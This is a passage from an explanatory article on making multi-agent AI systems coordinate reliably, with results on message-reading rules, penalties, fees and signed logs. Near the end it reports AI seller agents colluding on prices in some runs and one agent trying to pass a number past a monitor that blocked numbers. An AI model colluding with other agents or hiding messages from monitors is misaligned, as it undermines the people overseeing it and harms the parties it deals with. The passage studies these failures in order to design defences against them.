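One remedy is to make sure that agents read the messages they receive. In nearly all the group orders and bookings, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had read the message in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that had read it honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not.

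The researchers reran Claude teams' failed attempts with several changes. Some attempts succeed on a second try anyway, so the first row is the baseline:

| Change | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| **Only a lead agent can place the order** | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| **No order until the agent has read its messages** | 73.1% | 62.3% |
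| **The same rule, plus notes on items and confirmation from their owners** | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Drone suppliers over Dallas already face a comparable rule. When they file a plan, they must include the version numbers of the nearby plans they have checked. Such a rule doesn't depend on goodwill between the agents, because the platform enforces it. It ensures that an agent has received a message, but the message may still be false.

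The other remedies require more agreement. In the computing scenarios, adding a lead agent that directed the others always improved the result. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. At the clinic, agents received three extra instructions: book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before the call ends. These instructions raised success rates to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than their coordinators' rates.

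A hospital can give such instructions to every agent that uses its calendar, but two delivery firms are unlikely to accept a leader that can put the rival's parcels first, or a coordinator that sees everything both firms know. They might fear getting worse deals if their private information is known. In a bargaining test by Huang and colleagues, when the seller knew the highest price the buyer would pay, it got 56% of the gains from the deal in one set of negotiations and 68% in another, the largest shares at any level of knowledge. Partial knowledge had no consistent effect, and in one case the two sides almost never reached a deal.

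### Penalties, fees and signed records

A penalty deters an agent only if it falls mainly on that agent. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the total *T* exceeded 20, the server gave each agent

request × (20/*T*)².

If four agents request 4 units each and the fifth does the same, everyone gets 4. If the fifth requests 8 instead, requests total 24, and the fifth agent gets 5.6 units while the others get 2.8 each. Under this formula, a self-interested agent does best by requesting the maximum, whatever the others do, so the penalty mostly hurts agents that request less.

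The agents overloaded the server under all three sets of instructions the researchers tried. Telling them to prioritize avoiding overload reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it. A rule that delayed every drone operator equally when the airspace was fully reserved would have the same flaw.

Charging a fee to the agent responsible worked better. Three agents needed time on one processor, and an agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to promote each other until the third could not finish. When each promotion cost $80, the alliance broke down early and fewer runs ended with the third agent unable to finish. Six runs are weak evidence, but the result fits the theory.

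Comparing two agents' reports, as peer prediction does, works only if the agents don't coordinate their answers. Huang and colleagues tested for similar coordination among three sellers of identical goods that cost 10 to make. The sellers could exchange messages, and nobody had suggested that they cooperate. By the researchers' definition, the sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to think long-term, and three of five when the instructions also gave them a patient personality. In one run, all three opened at a price of 15 and soon agreed to avoid price wars.

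Secret coordination was harder. In ten runs with GPT-4o mini, one agent tried to get a number to another past a monitor that blocked any mention of numbers, and it failed every time. But the agents had not agreed on a code in advance, which two robots from the same firm easily could.

*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks in a protocol for privately owned agents that ask strangers for help. Each agent keeps a signed log of its exchanges and can add entries but not change old ones. If an agent signs two conflicting entries for the same position in its log, others can prove that it did so and blacklist it. Agents also record how useful each answer was, ask only those they trust enough, and check what they receive before storing it. When 40% of agents were malicious, task scores fell by only 3.5%. That figure measures the whole protocol, so the signed log may explain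 only part of the result.

A signature proves only who sent a report, so the relay drone could have signed all 72 of its false values. But the log would have preserved them, and a coordinator that knew the map could have checked them against it after the first round and warned the second drone before the next.
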